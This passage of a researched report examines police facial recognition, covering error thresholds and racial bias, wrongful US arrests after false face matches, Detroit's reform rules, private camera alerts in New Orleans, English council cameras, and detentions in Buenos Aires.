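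The third cause is the use of a single threshold. NIST explains that a system uses one fixed threshold because it usually cannot adjust to the person in the photograph. But the same threshold produces different false positive rates for different groups. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.75 gave a false positive rate of 2.4 per cent for White people. Interpolation between the measured values suggests that the threshold would have to be about 0.82 to give the same rate for Black people.

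Separate thresholds for each race would close that gap while missing few additional suspects, at least on sharp pictures. But the software or an operator would first have to judge the race of the person in the picture, and would sometimes get it wrong. A rule that openly treats people differently by race would also be hard to defend under British equality law. Some programs avoid classifying people by race and instead adjust each score for how much a gallery face resembles strangers in general. That takes extra computation, and the police would have to test whether it works on their own gallery.

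The simplest remedy is a high threshold for everyone, but this shifts the inequality from false positives to missed matches. At 0.90 the laboratory saw no false positives, but the program missed 13.1 per cent of Black people, 8.7 per cent of White people and 2.1 per cent of Asian people. Among Black men it missed 17 per cent. Missing a suspect may be unjust to the victim of the crime, though not to the suspect.

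The police rely most on human checking to deal with these errors. About 74 per cent of 291,341 searches returned at least one candidate, which means checking about 216,000 candidate lists a year. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectors found that some investigators did not know the results were only intelligence, and that some acted on a match without enough further enquiries. Checking takes staff time and training. It is also least reliable for the searches the program handles worst, because a longer list of lookalikes gives a hurried officer more chances to pick the wrong person.

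### Essex stops its vans

Essex Police, east of London, stopped using live facial recognition altogether in response to weaker evidence. The force last deployed its system, from the Israeli company Corsight, on 26 August 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The public learned of the pause in March 2026 from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office.

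In the University of Cambridge study behind it, 188 volunteers walked past the cameras during a real deployment in Chelmsford. Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reports that the system identified only about half of the volunteers on the watchlist. It identified men more often than women, and Black people significantly more often than people of other ethnic groups.

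This bias differs from the one in the national database because it concerns correct matches. Suppose, with invented figures, that every alert is correct but cameras find 60 per cent of wanted Black people and 45 per cent of wanted White people. A wanted White person then has a better chance of passing undetected. One possible explanation is that the developer trained the program too heavily on Black faces, according to The European Conservative's *Police Pause Facial Recognition After Higher Accuracy on Black Faces*, which relays a report in The Guardian.

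The study also recorded six false matches, four of them of Black people, who made up 23.8 per cent of the observations. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* reports that the researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this, but called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive". If every observation had been equally likely to produce a false match, four or more of the six would be of Black people about 3 per cent of the time. That calculation assumes the six matches were independent, so it would mean less if one volunteer had set off several of them.

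Essex Police had commissioned two academic reviews, which reached different conclusions on bias, according to Particle.news' *Essex Police Pause Live Facial Recognition After Bias Findings*. The force revised its policies and worked with the supplier on a software update, which it believes corrected the problem. By 20 March 2026 it was set to resume using live facial recognition, according to *BBC* (2026), Big Brother Watch's summary of the broadcaster's report.

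When Essex Police bought its system, it relied partly on evidence from the supplier, including American government test results from 2022 that are listed in its equality assessment (Essex Police, 2026). In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO told all forces to test routinely for bias from the technology, the training data or the make-up of the watchlist. Such tests are useful only if the force is willing to act on the results. Essex stopped using its vans for more than six months, which a single force could do because it had many other tactics. Every force in the country uses the national search, and they kept using it.

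## Wrongful arrests after a face search

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop he had been nowhere near. It was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a false face match. Officers had several chances to catch the mistake and missed them all. British police chiefs rely on officers to catch such mistakes before they harm anyone. Williams's lawsuit against the city made many of the police records public.

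### From a blurry still to a cell

In 2018 somebody stole several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A loss prevention firm working for Shinola sent the police a still from the security video, according to Criminal Legal News. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, calls the still blurry in its case summary, *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The Michigan State Police searched for the face in the state's gallery, which includes driving licence photographs and so can include residents who have never been arrested. The search software used two matching programs, one of them from NEC, which now supplies London's Met, and returned an expired licence photo of Williams as a possible match.

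A detective showed a security contractor Williams's photograph with five others. A line-up is meant to test the memory of somebody who saw the culprit, but this contractor had not been in the shop and knew the thief only from the same poor video. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), the contractor also knew that the suspect came from a face search, and looked at the still while choosing. The contractor therefore repeated by eye much the same comparison that the program had made between the still and Williams's face, but the police treated the result as separate evidence.

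The detective then applied for an arrest warrant and left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how weak both steps were. Officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours in a dirty, overcrowded cell. During questioning, one detective said, "I guess the computer got it wrong," but the police still released Williams only on bond. Two weeks later the prosecutor dropped the case but kept the option of charging him again if a witness from the shop picked him out of a line-up.

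### Why a witness picks the lookalike

A second line-up with a real eyewitness could have gone wrong too. Suppose fingerprints lead the police to an innocent man, and they show a witness his photograph alongside those of five other people who fit the description equally well. If the witness picks somebody, there is a one in six chance of it being him. If a face search led the police to him instead, the chance is likely to be higher, because he is in the line-up for looking like the culprit.

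A face search biases a line-up most when the culprit is not in the gallery. Suppose the gallery has 50,000 people of the culprit's sex, race and rough age, and the program ranks the one who looks most like him first. The police put that person in a line-up with five others who fit the same description. If all 50,005 were ranked by resemblance to the culprit, the chance that one of the five came first would be 5 ÷ 50,005, or about one in 10,000. The innocent candidate is therefore almost certain to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up. Witnesses forget, and they don't judge faces exactly as a program does, so they will pick him less often than this suggests, but far more often than the one time in six expected by chance.

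The table uses invented figures to show how this affects the value of a witness's choice. In each row the police hold 100 line-ups, half with a guilty suspect. Witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time, an ordinary innocent suspect 10 per cent and an innocent lookalike 50 per cent.

| How the police found the suspect | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Chance that a picked suspect is guilty |
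|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence unrelated to looks | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 86% |
| Face search | 30 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 55% |

Before the line-up, the chance that the suspect was guilty was 50 per cent. If a face search produced the suspect, the witness's choice raises that chance only to 55 per cent, although a detective may well believe it is closer to 86 per cent.

A larger gallery is more likely to include the culprit, but when it doesn't, the best lookalike is also more convincing. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls the result a "rigged lineup" and blames the procedure for every known wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a face search.

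### The cases since

Yu and Wessler of the national ACLU count at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States after such line-ups. The table lists some cases, with and without line-ups, and a fact in each that should have made the police doubt the match.

| Person | Arrest | Reason to doubt the match |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, February 2019 | DNA and fingerprint tests, still unfinished, would have pointed to someone else |
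| Michael Oliver | Detroit, July 2019 | He had tattoos all over his arms |
| Kimberlee Williams | Oklahoma, June 2021, for crimes in Maryland | Her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, February 2023 | She was eight months pregnant |
| Robert Dillon | Florida, August 2024 | The crime happened about 300 miles from his home |
| Trevis Williams | New York, April 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
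| Angela Lipps | Tennessee, July 2025, for crimes in North Dakota | She lived in another state |
| Alvi Choudhury | Southampton, January 2026 | The burglary happened more than 100 miles away |

A face program crops the picture to the face, so tattoos, pregnancy, height and weight don't affect the score. Officers could see these traits, or could have checked them against the footage and the witnesses' descriptions. In Oliver's case, even the face was unclear. The detective searched with a distorted still from the victim's phone that showed little more than a dark-skinned man in a red hoodie, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. Oliver spent more than two days in jail.

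Detroit police later limited face searches to serious crimes and required a second analyst to confirm each match. They have said that this policy would have ruled out searches in the Oliver and Robert Williams cases, which were both thefts. Woodruff was arrested after those changes. Police accused her of a robbery and carjacking, a crime serious enough for a search, and a witness picked her from a photo line-up. In *Woodruff v. Oliver*, the ACLU argued that neither the match nor the witness's choice gave the police probable cause, the level of evidence that American law requires for an arrest.

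Distance is the other recurring warning sign. A search of a gallery covering a whole state or country often returns a lookalike who lives hundreds of miles from the crime. It is easy to check whether that person could have been there, but Yu and Wessler list four cases in which police apparently didn't. Dillon's match scored 93 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025). That score measured how similar the faces were, not the chance that he was the culprit. Police accused him of trying to lure a 12-year-old girl and arrested him nine months after the incident. He sued, as CBS News reported in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026).

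Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after a face search wrongly linked her to the withdrawal of thousands of dollars from other people's accounts in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in the first county that the name came from facial recognition software. Police in the other two counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first investigation, so the result of an anonymous search looked like a human identification backed by another police force. Detectives compared the photographs and thought the two women looked similar. They did not hold a line-up or follow up the name on a fraudulent cheque.

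Lipps also spent six months in jail. US Marshals arrested the 50-year-old at gunpoint while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that she is suing for $10 million. The defendants include a detective and the city of Fargo, whose police had obtained the warrant.

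Orlando police used a decades-old mugshot of Beau Burgess. They put him in a line-up, and a hotel employee picked him. Prosecutors later dropped the case, according to Right on Crime, an American conservative group that campaigns on criminal justice. Under Orlando's written policy, a match was already only an investigative lead.

In the British case, *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that when two officers came to the front door of Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, he assumed they wanted footage from his video doorbell. British police can usually arrest on reasonable suspicion without a warrant, so they don't need a magistrate to review the evidence first. When officers stopped Shaun Thompson in London after a false alert from live face recognition, he could show his documents on the spot, but someone matched in a retrospective search may not learn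 of the match until officers arrive to arrest him, weeks or months after the crime.

Most of the Americans on Yu and Wessler's list are Black, which fits the unequal error rates of many programs. But Kimberlee Williams is white, and so is Dillon, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Even a program with equal error rates can return a lookalike when the culprit is not in the gallery.

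### At least fifteen Americans

By April 2026, Yu and Wessler had counted 14 wrongful arrests in the United States after a false match. The arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio brings the total to at least 15. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

The real number is almost certainly higher. A case reaches the list only if the person learns that the police used a face search, and police often don't disclose it. The AI Incident Database, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, records that some defendants never knew. In Kimberlee Williams's case, the police did not tell the court either. Somebody who pleads guilty to a lesser charge to get out of jail, or who cannot afford a lawyer, may never appear on any list. Williams was arrested in 2021, but the ACLU did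 not add her to its list until 2026, so other arrests from the past few years may still come to light. For the same reason, the rise from seven cases to 15 doesn't prove that wrongful arrests have become more common.

### People checking a candidate list

Police forces say that a person, not the program, decides whom to pursue. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), psychologist David White and colleagues at the University of New South Wales tested how well people judge such a program's matches, using a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants saw lists of candidates from a large store of passport photographs and tried to find the person in the application. They made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60 per cent of those for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better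 than students, but specially trained facial examiners did better than both by 20 percentage points.

The officers' result suggests that daily practice is not enough, perhaps because reviewers seldom find out when they were wrong. The experiment is old, and today's programs are much better at ranking the right person first when that person is in the gallery. The reviewer's main remaining job is to notice when the right person is not on the list. Better programs make that harder because the strangers they return look more like the person in the picture.

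Seeing the program's answer also changes the reviewer's judgement. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. They told some volunteers that a computer or another person had already judged the pair, and told others nothing. The earlier judgement moved the ratings by a full step on the scale. The volunteers could still tell matching pairs from different ones just as well, but they changed how much resemblance they needed to call two faces a match. The effect was the same whether the judgement supposedly came from a computer or a person, even though the volunteers trusted people's ability less.

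A reviewer who is told that the system found a match will accept more correct matches and more false ones than a reviewer who isn't. This does little harm if nearly all the reported matches are correct, but a lot if the culprit is often missing from the gallery. A second reviewer who knows the first one's decision is influenced in the same way. A better check would give the second reviewer the probe image and the whole candidate list, without the scores or the first reviewer's choice, and make "none of these" a normal answer.

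The results from laboratory volunteers may not carry over exactly to detectives. Unlike the volunteers, detectives can look for other evidence, but they are also under pressure to find a suspect. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites the Washington Post's finding that officers routinely arrest the most likely match without investigating first.

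### Detroit's rules

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 and paid him $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The city did not admit liability but agreed to new rules, which are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). Nearly every step that led to Williams's arrest would now break one of these rules. The court can enforce them until June 2028, and the police may not propose weakening them before then.

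| What happened to Williams | Detroit's rule since 2024 |
|---|---|
| Police searched for a shoplifter | Only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and first-degree home invasion |
| The still was blurry | Examiners must reject unsuitable pictures and list any flaws in the ones they use |
| The match led straight to a line-up | A supervisor must first confirm that reliable, independent evidence points to the suspect |
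| The "witness" had only watched the video | Only people who saw the culprit in person may view a line-up |
| The contractor knew about the face search | Officers may not tell the witness, and whoever runs the line-up must not know who the suspect is |
| The warrant application left out the weaknesses | Police must attach the search report, and two commanders must approve the request in writing |

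The rule requiring independent evidence before a line-up matters most, because it deals directly with the lookalike problem. If an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time, the witness gets no hints, but the lookalike is still in the line-up. A match and a line-up choice also aren't enough for an arrest, and the police need further independent evidence, such as DNA or phone data. But the rules set no minimum strength for this evidence, and phone data that places a suspect somewhere in the same district would also fit thousands of other people.

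Examiners must report how many pictures of the same person the gallery holds and when each was taken. If it holds five pictures of a man and the search returned only the oldest, that is a reason to doubt the match. A second examiner and a supervisor must also sign off on each lead. The experiments suggest that the second examiner shouldn't know the first one's choice, but the rules don't require this. Every lead carries a warning that any result is false if the suspect has no photo in the gallery.

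Detroit police may run face search only on still images, not on live or recorded video, so they can't operate a system like London's. Officers who break the rules can be dismissed. The police must send weekly reports on their searches to a civilian board. They also had to audit all arrests and warrants that followed a face search between February 2017 and August 2023, and tell the prosecutor if a case rested on a match alone or on just a match and a line-up.

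Face searches by Detroit police have fallen by 91 per cent since 2023, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of the searches that police no longer run would have solved a crime. Detroit's rules apply only to the city's own police, but about 580 agencies and their subdivisions have access to Michigan's photo gallery, according to records obtained by the EFF, an American digital rights group.

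### Indiana and Kentucky

Yu and Wessler report that Indiana has passed a law with a protection similar to Detroit's, and that more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using the technology at all.

On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled in Osorio's Kentucky lawsuit that the constitution forbids arrests on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, for now, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued personally unless they violated a clearly established right. The local police policy, like Orlando's, already said that a match could not establish a suspect's identity. After the ruling, an officer who ignores such a policy also risks having to defend that decision in court.

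The decision is an early one by a single trial judge who has yet to hear the evidence. It also leaves open what counts as corroboration. In the Burgess case, the police had a match and a witness who picked out the suspect. A detective could argue that this was enough, although it would not be under Detroit's rules. If courts elsewhere accept that argument, police could meet the Kentucky standard by holding the kind of line-up that contributed to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest.

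### Few cases, many searches

Supporters of the technology called Williams's arrest an isolated mistake, and the 15 known cases in the United States over several years are few compared with the number of searches police run. In Britain, the Home Office says that facial recognition helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. The UK government also says police are confident that their training and procedures protect the public from the bias in the national search. But in its August 2026 audits, the data regulator found that retrospective search complied with data protection rules less well than live facial recognition, and that staff training and senior oversight needed urgent improvement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

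Counting wrongful arrests per search also understates the risk to the people police arrest. Suppose one British search in 100 led to an arrest, and one in 100 of those arrests was a mistake. With 291,341 searches a year, police would arrest about 29 innocent people, which is one per 10,000 searches but one per 100 arrests. Both rates are invented for this example, because neither can be calculated from the published search counts.

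To test their argument, police forces would need to publish how many arrests followed a match, how many of those people turned out to be innocent, and what other evidence officers had at the time. They would also need the same figures for arrests that began with a tip from the public or a witness. Witnesses also make mistakes, and a face search may clear an innocent suspect by pointing to the real culprit. If arrests after a face search went wrong less often than those after a tip, the police would have a strong case. Detroit's audit is a start because it sorts past arrests by the evidence behind them, but an arrest with little evidence may still have caught the right person.

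A force could also measure the errors of its program and staff together by mixing test cases into their normal work. Examiners would receive pictures of volunteers, only some of whom were in the gallery, without knowing which cases were tests. The force would then count how often an examiner named a suspect when the volunteer was not in the gallery.

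## Face alerts from cameras the police do not run: New Orleans and two English councils

New Orleans, like Detroit, has rules on police face search, but for about two years its officers received live face alerts from a camera network that the city did not run. The network belongs to Project NOLA, a nonprofit that Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded in 2009. In England, at least two councils now run face matching on their own cameras.

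### Five thousand cameras on private walls

Project NOLA gathers video from more than 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and hotels. The owners, called hosts, pay a fee that starts at $20 a month, according to Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. Project NOLA added live facial recognition in 2022. About 200 of the more advanced cameras can use it, mostly in the French Quarter nightlife district and the business districts beside it.

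Lagarde and one other supervisor make the list of people the cameras look for. Many are people whom the authorities have publicly said they want for a serious crime, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Others are people Lagarde tracks on his own initiative because he thinks they are involved in such crimes. In Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), an alert sounds for the "Tier Two Hot List", which Lagarde says means somebody recently seen with a gun and involved in gang activity. A private citizen can therefore put a person on the list without a warrant, and Lagarde says the police can neither add nor remove anyone.

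Accounts of the list's length differ widely. Michigan Public put it at about 250 people in December 2025, while the ACLU (2025), summarising a Washington Post investigation, described tens of thousands of faces from police mugshots. Lagarde may have shortened the list, or the larger figure may describe a gallery for searching recorded video. With the same software and threshold, a list of 10,000 would produce about 40 times as many false alerts as a list of 250.

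Lagarde also says the system produces hundreds of hits on busy days. London's Metropolitan Police, with a list of more than 16,000, averaged about ten alerts per deployment in 2026. Either the same few people repeatedly set off alerts in New Orleans as they pass different cameras, or many of the hits are wrong. Lagarde describes the software as a "mashup of multiple algorithms", so NIST's results for any single program would not show which explanation is right.

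### An app instead of a request form

The New Orleans council banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, after the news site The Lens revealed that officers had been using it despite years of official denials. In July 2022, with violent crime rising and the police short of officers, the council voted 4–2 to lift the ban, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). A second ordinance in August required the police to report their searches to the council. The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reported that the sponsors had wanted a judge to approve each search, but the judges asked for more information first, and the council passed the ordinance without that requirement.

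Under the 2022 rules, police could use face search only for violent crimes and missing people, and never for general surveillance of public places. According to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, an officer had to exhaust other methods, get a supervisor's permission and have a photo sent to a state centre, where several analysts had to agree on a match. In 2023 officers made 19 requests, and one produced a useful match. Several officers told auditors they were reluctant to ask again because answers were slow and matches unlikely.

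Project NOLA, a nonprofit that had no contract with the city, offered officers a much quicker route. They downloaded an app, signed up, and received the name and location of a possible match by phone.

Whether this broke the ordinance depends on what counts as volunteered evidence. Officers could ask a third party for face evidence about a specific crime, and could use face evidence that somebody offered. Lagarde says the police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, assured him that the alerts complied. His position has some logic, since the police may act on a call from a bar owner who recognises a wanted man. But an officer who signs up for the app has asked in advance for every future match, whatever the crime, so an alert is hard to describe as an unprompted tip.

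### The press investigation and the pause

The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the police had used the alerts since 2023, kept no records of them and seldom mentioned them in investigative reports. The police also left them out of the reports that the council required. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, adds that nobody told the people arrested about the alerts, so they could not challenge the match in court.

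By then Kirkpatrick had stopped the alerts. The Post began asking for records in February, and in April a police captain warned that the alerts could be a problem. Kirkpatrick stopped them first in the district that includes the French Quarter and, a few weeks later, across the city.

The pause covered only automatic alerts to city officers. Project NOLA's staff still received alerts and passed locations to the police by phone, text and email, according to Reason. State police and federal agencies kept getting alerts directly. Matthew Wollenweber, a computer security engineer, obtained emails showing that in November 2025 city officers were still sending Lagarde photos of suspects to locate. He filed a complaint, which the department dismissed, saying these requests were not a "use" of facial recognition.

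Two council members had meanwhile proposed legalising live alerts from contracted partners. The proposal would have required Project NOLA to report every quarter on its scans, watchlists, matches, accuracy and the resulting arrests, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*. One of the sponsors withdrew it in August 2025. His campaign said it needed more study, including of a new state law on immigration enforcement. Critics of the alerts welcomed the withdrawal, but the proposal would have produced the first systematic figures on how well the alerts work.

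Kirkpatrick would prefer the city to run its own system, with a ban on identifying people at protests. "You cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise," she told Michigan Public. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana replied that no city ordinance could stop the state or federal government from taking over such a system. She thinks that without a clearer ban, the city has "defaulted to a private model".

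The council had not replaced the 2022 rules by April 2026, and in August Current Affairs described the network as still growing. The city has become warier of surveillance money. On 31 August the administration of Mayor Helena Moreno, who as a council member had opposed lifting the ban, said that it would not apply to a $300 million federal programme that pays for high-tech policing in cities that cooperate with mass deportations (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said "No."*). The council also voted in August to require quarterly public reports on police drones (*New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands*, 2026), but no such requirement covers Project NOLA's face alerts.

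### Thirty-four arrests and thirteen searches

The operators' strongest example is the search for ten men who escaped from the city's jail on 16 May 2025. The state police sent Project NOLA the men's details at 10:35 a.m., and within ten minutes the cameras had found two of them in the French Quarter, which led to one arrest, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025). A patrol with printed photographs would probably not have done as well. The Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face Value* also credits Project NOLA with helping police establish that the man who drove into a French Quarter crowd on 1 January 2025 had acted alone. That case is evidence that cameras and recorded footage are useful, but it is little evidence for face matching.

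Project NOLA claimed on Facebook to have played a part in at least 34 arrests, but the Post struggled to verify the number, according to Ars Technica's *New Orleans called out for sketchiest use of facial recognition* (2025). If the figure is complete and covers the two years of alerts, that is about one arrest every three weeks from 200 cameras. Kirkpatrick ordered a review to count the arrests, the wrong matches and the officers who used the alerts, eWeek reported. A year later, the ACLU was still relying on Wollenweber's records requests to learn how officers used the system.

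The independent figures cover only the official route through the state centre. AH Datalytics, a consultant to the council, found that the police ran 13 searches between October 2022 and July 2023. Five returned a possible name, two of those were bad matches, and none led to the arrest of the person matched. Eye on Surveillance, a local campaign group, took this as confirmation that mass camera systems don't work. But the results are weak evidence about the 34 arrests, because the searches were meant to identify strangers and Project NOLA mostly looks for known people. All 15 people the police had asked the centre to identify, including two whose searches never ran, were Black, which indicates that Black people bear the errors.

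Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a government system because any host who loses trust in it can unplug the camera. He refuses to let city police run their own face searches, and says he asks for a case number with every request. In September 2025, after footage of a homicide reached the makers of a television show, he cut off the police's remote access to the cameras. He restored it after meeting Kirkpatrick on 4 November, but the face alerts stayed off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*.

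That episode supports his claim to be independent of the police, but it also means that one man can decide what a police force may see. Hosts can only withdraw their cameras, and the people filmed on Bourbon Street can't do even that and have no say over the list. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worries that surveillance "by the community" will get around the constitutional limits on police tracking.

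Wollenweber's security findings are more damaging to Lagarde's case. He told Stanley that most of the cameras had a predictable password, that users shared accounts, and that Project NOLA had sent videos of suspects through online folders that anyone could open.

### Preston and North Tyneside

In the two English cases, local councils run the cameras. *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (Liberty Investigates, 2026), a joint investigation with The Times, found through freedom of information requests that Preston council has facial recognition enabled on 130 cameras and North Tyneside council on 193. Neither council consulted the public first.

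North Tyneside, in the north-east, runs watchlists on all 193 cameras, and people are added to the lists at the request of Northumbria Police. A council document lists the purposes as detecting crime, looking for vulnerable people and tracking "suspicious persons and activity". The council's press release mentioned "anti-social behaviour and other offences", a much lower threshold than the violent crimes in the New Orleans ordinance. Helen Bell, a Green councillor, said the council had talked about cost and safety without being clear about what the cameras were.

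Many of the cameras are in housing blocks, where a false match may recur more often than on a shopping street. A resident who resembles someone on the list could set off an alert every time they come home.

Preston council, in north-west England, says it uses the technology to deter and detect crime, anti-social behaviour, violence and aggression. It also says that only one camera has a watchlist, which contains people banned from the town hall. That camera is in the centre where residents go for help with welfare and benefits, so a false match could interfere with somebody's access to support. The other 129 cameras have no watchlist, so they cannot raise alerts. Their recordings might still be searchable by face, depending on how the council has set up the system. Lancashire Police officers can watch the live feeds during an investigation.

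### A setting on a camera already in place

Both councils could start matching faces without a van, a sign or a team of officers. Many modern cameras come with face matching built in, alongside functions such as detecting weapons or trespass, and the user chooses which to switch on. *Urban-Semantic Computer Vision* (Vanky and Le, 2023) cites a 2021 forecast that more than 65 per cent of cameras shipped in 2025 would contain an AI chip. Project NOLA spent more than a decade building its network before it added face matching, and Hong Kong's police also added it to cameras already in place.

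Public attention therefore usually goes to the purchase of cameras, which may happen years before anyone searches for a face. Some councils may not be sure whether they use facial recognition. Cambridgeshire, Blaby and Buckinghamshire told the website Comparitech that they did, then told Liberty Investigates that they did not. Requiring fresh approval whenever an operator switched on face matching would cover cameras already installed, which a rule about buying equipment would miss.

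Rules can also fail to cover the organisation running the cameras. The New Orleans ordinance restricts the police, but Project NOLA is a separate organisation. In England, the Met's policy on live facial recognition does not apply to councils. Data protection, human rights and equality law do, so a resident could bring a challenge like the one Ed Bridges won against South Wales Police. The government has promised two codes of practice, one for police and one for businesses, and a council does not fit neatly under either.

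### Who must disclose, log and delete

| | Project NOLA | New Orleans police | The two councils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Exempt from many public records rules; plans to publish counts of police requests | Must report face searches to the city council | Must answer freedom of information requests |
| Log | Its own choice; says it asks police for a case number | A request form and a supervisor's approval for each search | Data protection law requires records of how they use personal data, but no public log of searches |
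| Delete | Its own policy: video after about 10 days, face recognition data after about 30 | A draft policy would remove a person's data once the investigation no longer needs it, unless a warrant is outstanding | No fixed period, but no longer than necessary |

The New Orleans Police Department's draft *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* would close part of the gap. A lieutenant would have to approve each request in writing. Officers would have to log every request and use, including those that go through an outside body, along with the crime, the suspect's race, and whether a match or arrest followed. They could not use face search for immigration enforcement or hold a line-up based on a match alone.

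Under this draft, photos officers email to Lagarde would clearly count as requests, but the tips he sends unasked would not. The department has already interpreted "use" narrowly.

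## Buenos Aires and Moscow: searches for people who were not wanted criminals

Buenos Aires police were allowed to search the street cameras only for people wanted by a court, nearly all of whom were on a single national list. When an expert examined the system's databases in 2022, about one in five of the people in them was not on that list. In Moscow, police used face search to trace a man who had protested alone in the metro, and no Russian law clearly forbade the search.

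### A warrant list becomes a watchlist

The Buenos Aires city government launched its Fugitive Facial Recognition System on 25 April 2019. *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026) reports that the mayor, Horacio Rodríguez Larreta, presented it as a tool that would look only for fugitives and not intrude on anyone else's privacy. The Argentine company Danaide installed it. The matching software reportedly came from the Russian company NtechLab, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires's facial recognition system to be examined by court*.

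The gallery combined data from two national databases. CONARC, the list of people whom Argentine courts want, holds names and identity numbers but no photographs. Every morning at seven, the city's computers downloaded the changes to the list, sent each new identity number to the national civil register, RENAPER, and received a photograph. Nobody checked the additions by hand. City officials explained this to a judge who inspected their monitoring centre in November 2021, and their answers appear in the main judgment on the system, *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (2022). The city had 300 software licences, which it could move among its 9,500 cameras, and the system could hold at most 100,000 faces. After an alert, an officer stopped the person, checked their identity and asked the court what to do.

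By the end of October 2019, six months after launch, the city had handed 1,648 people over to the courts. London's Metropolitan Police took a year to make 962 arrests with live facial recognition. The deputy mayor, Emmanuel Ferrario, later claimed the system had caught more than 2,000 murderers and rapists, according to El Cronista's *El vicejefe de Gobierno porteño cruzó a Milei*. That description is doubtful because CONARC also lists people who missed a court date or whose address a judge wants to know.

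### The right face on the wrong warrant

On 7 May 2019, police stopped a man at Retiro station because of an alert. The warrant was for somebody with a different surname, but it carried his identity number. Officials wrote to the police and the office that keeps the list, asking them to remove the entry, but it was still there six months later. In June, police held another man for more than three hours over a 2002 armed robbery case, and took his fingerprints and photograph. In July, eight officers chased a woman through Retiro over a warrant that a court had reportedly withdrawn. The city's ombudsman collected these cases.

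In the first two cases, the program had probably matched the face correctly. The photograph in the gallery did show the man who walked past, but a wrong identity number had attached it to somebody else's warrant. The city could therefore say that the system had produced no false positives since some adjustments in September 2019, and blame the wrongful detentions on errors in CONARC. Judge Elena Liberatori rejected this defence. She reasoned that the law made CONARC the system's gallery, so the city had to consider the list and the cameras together. The official in charge of the list had warned that using it this way could lead to wrongful detentions, because clerks make mistakes and courts are slow to report changes. A clean-up in October 2020 cut the list from 46,000 records to 33,000.

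Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023) reports that, according to the case against the system, 141 of the 1,648 people detained, or about one in 12, had no warrant against them. The Argentine Observatory of Computer Law (ODIA), which brought the case, also calculated that the system was only 54 per cent effective, by dividing those 1,648 people by 3,059 alerts. This figure is much weaker evidence, because the alerts run only to mid-August and the detentions to the end of October. A low ratio also would not prove that the matches were wrong, since only about half of the Met's alerts lead to an arrest, although nearly all of them are correct.

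### Nearly ten million requests for photographs

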